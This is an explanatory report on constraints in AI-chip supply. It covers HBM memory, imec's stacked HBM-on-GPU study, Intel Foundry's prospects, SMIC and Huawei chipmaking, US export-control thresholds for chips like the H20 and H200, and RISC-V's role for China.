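The vias in HBM take up space that could otherwise store data. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while a comparable ordinary DRAM chip from the company stores 0.296. HBM3 therefore needs 85% more silicon to store the same amount of data. Manufacturers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but the main bottleneck is the special equipment for making vias.

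Stacking causes further losses, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of working, 89% of stacks would work. At 97% per layer, only 69% would.

By 2026 memory had become a more serious constraint than packaging. TechInsights' *The Chip Observer* says advanced logic chips are in tight supply, but memory, especially HBM, is reshaping the whole market. Every wafer a manufacturer switches to HBM is one fewer for phones and PCs. Cutress has made no known forecast of HBM supply.

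### Putting the memory on top of the GPU

Placing HBM on top of the GPU instead of beside it would make the package take up less space and could shorten the connections. Engineers from imec, a Belgian research institute, presented a study of this idea at IEDM in December 2025. More Than Moore covered the study that month in *An in-depth look at a recent research paper that offered a roadmap*, written by Gavin Bonshor rather than Cutress.

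Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2025) simulated the design in *Breaking Thermal Bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU Integration via System-Technology Co-Optimization*. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), the model had four HBM stacks, each with 12 layers of DRAM, on top of one GPU. The cooling was above the memory, so the GPU's heat had to pass through the stacks to escape. Under a realistic AI training load, the GPU reached 141.7°C, far too hot for either part to work. With the same cooling but the memory beside the GPU, the GPU reached 69.1°C.

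The engineers then tested several remedies together. They removed the base chip from each HBM stack, merged DRAM layers and improved the flow of heat through the silicon. They also cooled the package from both sides and slowed the GPU. With these changes, the peak temperature fell to 70.8°C, nearly the same as in the side-by-side design.

Halving the GPU's clock speed brought the temperature from 120°C to below 100°C, a key target for the memory, but slowed training by 28%. The slowdown was less than 50% because a lower clock speed makes no difference while the GPU is waiting for data.

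Imec says the stacked package still does more work per unit of area. At the sizes used earlier, a GPU with four stacks beside it takes up 1,298 square millimetres, while one with the stacks on top takes up 858, or 34% less. If the stacked version works 28% more slowly, its output per square millimetre is still about 9% higher, before counting any benefit from faster memory connections. Stacking could therefore relieve pressure on packaging area, but not the memory shortage, because a customer would need more GPUs to do the same work and each would still need 48 layers of scarce DRAM.

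### Intel's search for outside customers

Intel is the main American alternative to TSMC for leading-edge chips. It has traditionally made chips mostly for itself, and much of a factory's cost is the same whether it is full or half empty. Smith and Cutress said Intel was losing business because AMD was taking its customers and some of Intel's own design teams were sending work to TSMC. Orders from other companies would help fill Intel's factories and pay for the next node.

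Cutress alone signed More Than Moore's "Hallowe'en" post on the third quarter of 2024. Intel (2024) reported revenue of $13.3 billion for that quarter, but also $15.9 billion of impairments, or reductions in the stated value of its assets. Cutress and Smith both signed the posts on the fourth quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025.

The joint post of July 2025 gives the fullest account of Intel's foundry division, which had quarterly revenue of $4.4 billion and an operating loss of $3.2 billion. Its newest node, 18A, had attracted few outside customers. Lip-Bu Tan, the new chief executive, had said there would be "no more blank checks" and that investment in the following node, 14A, would depend on confirmed orders. Smith and Cutress asked whether Intel would build any 14A capacity if its own products were the only major user, and whether those products could make the node profitable.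 They concluded that a large expansion was not guaranteed.

*Intel 2025 Q2 Financials* notes that Intel had lowered its revenue forecast for packaging other companies' chips, and calls this odd because packaging capacity had been limiting the supply of AI accelerators for several quarters. It does not establish why customers who were short of CoWoS packaging had not turned to Intel.

Intel's position has since improved. The US government took a 10% stake, although The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025) reported no known political pressure on chip companies to use Intel's factories. Intel (2025) announced that its Arizona factory for 18A was fully operational. Smith and Cutress found in July 2025 that Intel was struggling to fill most of its capacity, but MarketBeat (2026) reported that it was short of supply by January 2026.

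Packaging also recovered. Zuhair reports in *Intel Foundry Breakeven Target For 2027 Now Looks a Lot More Real* that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expected packaging to bring in billions of dollars. The foundry's target of breaking even in 2027 is earlier than the "end of the decade" that Smith and Cutress gave for profitability.

The evidence on outside wafer customers is weaker. In February 2026, Tan said that a couple of them were "knocking on my door" about 18A and that yields, the share of chips that work, were improving by 7–8% a month, according to Fintool's *Intel CEO Says Customers 'Knocking on the Door' for 18A Chips* (2026). He did not give the yield itself, which a customer would also need to know. Wccftech's *Intel Gives Rundown on 14A, 18A and Advanced Packaging Opportunities* reports that Apple was testing an improved version, 18A-P, and presents it as an alternative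 to TSMC's overbooked 3nm node, but Intel had not announced a commitment from Apple.

Smith and Cutress were therefore too pessimistic about packaging and spare capacity, at least over the following year. Whether their doubt about 14A was justified depends on decisions that Intel expects customers to make between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. Even a firm order would take time to increase the supply of AI chips, since Intel plans only trial production on 14A in late 2027, according to Alpha Spread.

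Cutress's March 2025 appearance on @HPCpodcast also covered global chip manufacturing, but insideHPC's summary does not include his views on it.

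## Chinese chipmaking, US export controls and RISC-V

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. They prevent China's largest foundry, SMIC, from buying EUV machines, and they prevent Huawei, the Chinese company that develops the Ascend AI accelerators, from ordering advanced chips from TSMC, Samsung or Intel. The United States leads the controls, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes EUV machines, cooperates. Cutress has talked about how the restrictions changed Huawei's plans. He has made no known statement on SMIC's 7nm process, on Ascend or on whether the controls work.

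### Cutress on Huawei's plans without EUV

In late May 2026, Huawei presented what it calls tau scaling at ISCAS, an engineering conference. Tau stands for the time that signals and data take to move through a system. Huawei wants to measure progress by reductions in that time instead of in transistor size. Its main method, LogicFolding, splits one block of circuitry across two or more stacked chips. Huawei said that by 2031 this would give it a transistor density equivalent to that of the 14A-class nodes TSMC and Intel are developing.

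Cutress responded that week on TechTechPotato. Zafar reports in *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law* that Cutress said Huawei was redefining its goals because US sanctions had cut off its access to EUV and foreign foundries. Cutress didn't think tau scaling was a bad idea, but he would have advised Huawei to "be a bit more humble about it", since AMD was already showing stacked chips in 2021.

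His main objection was to the density figure. He compared Huawei's method to adding a second storey with three bedrooms to a three-bedroom bungalow. The plot then holds twice as many bedrooms, but each floor is as crowded as before. Chipmakers count transistors per area of silicon, the equivalent of bedrooms per floor, while Huawei had used the equivalent of bedrooms per plot. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) make the same objection with numbers in a SemiAnalysis study, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million transistors per square millimetre, but AMD's MI450X reaches 460 million in 2026 when counted Huawei's way.

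Cutress took another of Huawei's claims more seriously. Huawei plans to join its stacked chips with connections 2 microns apart, whereas the first such product from TSMC and AMD had them 9 microns apart. That would fit about 20 times as many connections into the same area, and Cutress said it would lead the market by a wide margin. He doubted that Huawei could mass-produce these chips soon, because a factory may not be able to repeat a laboratory result ten million times.

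He also suspected that AI had written Huawei's paper, because of its short sentences and vocabulary. This is weak evidence, and he accepted that AI might only have helped translate it. The video's description leaves out that doubt and states as fact that the paper "is written with AI". Nenni reproduces the description in *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*.

### How SMIC makes 7nm-class chips

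SMIC prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. In a single exposure, DUV can at best print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. The finest layers of a 7nm-class chip need lines less than half that distance apart, so SMIC has to multiply the lines after printing them.

Ahmad and Wagner worked out SMIC's patterning steps from cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SMIC makes for Huawei on N+3, its third 7nm-class node. For the transistors, SMIC prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the guide lines. The film from the two sides of each guide line remains, which leaves twice as many lines, 64 nanometres apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres. SMIC then needs further exposures to cut the lines where a circuit should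 end, and each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the others.

Every extra step takes time on machines that SMIC has trouble replacing, so a factory with a fixed set of machines finishes fewer wafers. Each step can also introduce defects or misalignment, which lowers yield.

The results are still impressive. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which TSMC could use EUV to make. But N6 is several generations old, and Intel's 18A is far denser than either. The Kirin also uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs, so SMIC's own disadvantage is smaller.

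### Why Ascend is harder to make than a phone chip

Low yields do more damage to large chips, because a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is roughly:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate. If it were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 76% of phone chips the size of the Kirin (140 square millimetres) would work, but only 30% of 600-square-millimetre accelerator chips would. One wafer would produce about 380 working phone chips or 35 working accelerator chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) says SMIC gave Ascend a small share of its capacity because phone chips made more business sense.

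SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be the more advanced 910C. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The two figures may measure different things, because Huawei has also used chips made from TSMC wafers, which would count as Huawei shipments but not as Chinese production. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that Huawei obtained thousands of these advanced wafers through intermediaries such as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

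SMIC may no longer be the main constraint on Ascend production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity could supply more than a million Ascend chips, and identifies HBM as the bottleneck. China had imported about 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about two and a half years of production at the 2025 rate, if Huawei used the stacks for nothing else. After that, Huawei would depend on Chinese HBM or on smuggling. The estimates of SMIC's capacity and yield come from SemiAnalysis's own model, so they are less certain than the import figures.

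### How the US rules measure a chip

The first rule on AI chips, from October 2022, required a licence for any chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second, and later made the H800 by reducing the H100's link speed.

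The October 2023 rule dropped the link speed, so slowing the links no longer helped. It kept the processing score under the name of total processing performance and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Walton explains that the density test was meant to stop customers from building supercomputers out of many weaker chips. A data-centre chip now falls under the controls if it meets any of these conditions:

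- total processing performance of at least 4,800
- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

Chips that only just meet the second or third condition are treated somewhat less strictly than the most powerful ones. TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* quotes Nvidia's list of affected products, which includes the A800, the H800 and even a gaming graphics card.

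Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs up to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 square millimetres:

total processing performance = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 therefore falls about 1% below the 2,400 limit. It exceeds 1,600, but its density is below 3.2, so it does not meet the third condition either.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
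|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H20 is as large as the H100 but has less than a sixth of its computing power. Its size helped it pass the export controls, because the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the performance density limit of 3.2. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the government draws lines and new chips appear just below them.

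Neither formula included memory. Nvidia equipped the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM that delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Reading the model from memory usually limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user, so the H20 could be about 19% faster than the H100 at that task. The H20 was good for inference, though poor for training. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, made this a central argument against the sales while Chinese companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion.

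### From the H20 ban to the end of H200 sales

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, but three months later it changed its mind. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced on a visit to China on 15 July that sales would resume, and said he hoped to sell better chips there too. Asia Times reported that the news made some people in China worry about relying on foreign chips. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025).

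Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as an attempt to return to the policy from before October 2022, when Washington was content to keep China dependent on slightly older American technology. Rhodium argues that by 2025 China was determined to end that dependence.

The Trump administration next approved the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. Its total processing performance is almost seven times the H20's. The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that officials would no longer presume that they should refuse a licence. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits now cover memory as well as processing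 performance, and the H200 meets both, at 15,824 and 4,800. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Few H200s reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Kessler's office was probably not holding them back, since *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) reports that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China also restricted imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing approved each import separately. Each company's American licence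 was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. The government had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's own decision. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said national security was changing its market in major ways.

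### What the controls cost Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 for H20s and components that it no longer expected to sell, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected to lose (Nvidia, 2025). It sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The charge alone was about 10% of the quarter's revenue of $44.1 billion. Smith and Cutress summed up these results as a "China Headwind". Within 18 months, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had grown to more than two and a half times its April 2025 level, so losing most of its Chinese business did not stop its growth.

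AMD's reduced accelerator for China, the MI308, came under the same restrictions. AMD expected about $800 million in charges in the second quarter of 2025, which would reduce its gross margin from 54% to 43% (Jon Peddie Research, 2025). The charges were 11% of its expected revenue, almost the same share as Nvidia's. AMD also expected to lose $1.5 billion of sales over the year (Counterpoint Research, 2025). Smith and Cutress nevertheless subtitled their post on AMD's results "Solid Momentum and Outlook, Despite New Export Rules" (More Than Moore). Both subtitles present the controls as a cost that the companies could absorb.

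### Have the controls worked?

Chris McGuire makes a strong case that US export controls have worked. He is partly defending his own work, since he worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, while the Biden administration was writing the main rules. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he says China will not make a chip as good as the H100 until the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia. He estimates that the best American chip has about four times the performance of the best Chinese one, and expects Nvidia's chip of late 2027 to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip of that year. To match one of those Nvidia chips, Huawei would have to connect 26 of its own, all of which would need scarce high-bandwidth memory.

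Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, took the opposite view. Huawei had just released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7nm-class SMIC chip, and they wrote that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". The controls were meant to limit China's ability to make the most advanced chips, yet SMIC was making chips that many people had thought required EUV. The phone showed that the controls had gaps, but not that tighter ones would fail. Fuller (2023) argued that SMIC had succeeded because American officials were still granting licences for chipmaking tools too freely.

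SemiAnalysis's view has since moved closer to McGuire's. Ahmad, who had signed the 2023 article, wrote with Wagner in 2026 that the controls had forced China to make chips in a more expensive way but had not stopped it, and that China was not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Their history of Huawei supports this. In 2020 Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for TSMC's 5nm node, but six years later Huawei's newest phone chip is made on a less advanced node. But they warn that SMIC is licensing its methods to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, so controls aimed at SMIC alone will have less effect.

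Huang's argument was commercial. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that Chinese suppliers had taken the rest, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). He had an obvious interest in selling there, but his argument doesn't depend on that, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to spend its money elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the resulting disagreement between people who want to sell chips so that China keeps relying on American companies and people who think sales would fill a gap that China's own industry cannot.

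The answer depends partly on whether Huawei would have tried less hard if Nvidia had been free to sell to China. China already had a policy of technological self-reliance, which suggests sales would have slowed its efforts only a little. US policy on chips has also conflicted with its policy on chipmaking tools. Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia* points out that Washington was letting China buy 5nm-class GPUs while still restricting the tools for making chips at 16nm and below.

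Cutress's remarks on Huawei match SemiAnalysis's later view on one point, that sanctions pushed the company towards stacking earlier than its competitors. His remarks don't show whether he thinks the benefits of the controls outweigh their drawbacks.

### What RISC-V can and cannot do for China

A foreign supplier might also withhold a chip's instruction set. Arm could refuse a Chinese company a licence, but RISC-V requires none, and nobody can withdraw the published standard from a company that already uses it. TechPowerUp explains that RISC-V also lets designers add their own instructions for a particular job.

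The standard also does not depend on any single company. This mattered in October 2023, when Cutress reported trouble at SiFive, an American firm that the inventors of RISC-V had founded in 2015 to sell processor designs based on it. Early that month, SiFive's managers told reporters that it had 350 design wins and that only Arm was a serious competitor. Two weeks later, Cutress broke the news of layoffs, according to The Chip Letter. He had heard from several sources that the company was going through major changes, and called his post "The Risk of RISC-V". If SiFive had closed, its customers would have lost a supplier, but anyone could still have designed a RISC-V chip.

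In January 2026 Cutress interviewed Krste Asanović, who helped create RISC-V in 2010 and co-founded SiFive. Asanović is chief architect of both SiFive and RISC-V International, the body that maintains the standard. In *One ISA, Infinite Use Cases* (2026), a RISC-V International article from the same month, he connects RISC-V with chips built for particular workloads. This appeals to designers of AI accelerators such as Tenstorrent, which already builds RISC-V cores into its chips.

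RISC-V doesn't exempt a chip from the export rules, because total processing performance depends on how much arithmetic a chip can do, not on its instruction set. An accelerator that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800 whether its cores use RISC-V, Arm or something else, and TSMC would need an American licence to make it for a Chinese customer. The designer could go to SMIC instead, but would face the same low yields and shortage of HBM as Huawei.

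Design software is another obstacle. The United States restricted tools for the most advanced chips in 2022, and in 2025 it extended the restrictions to much more of the software from Synopsys and Cadence, the main American suppliers. It lifted the broader ban within two months as part of a trade deal over rare earths. Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist, still cannot use the American tools and has had to develop its own with SMIC and Chinese universities.
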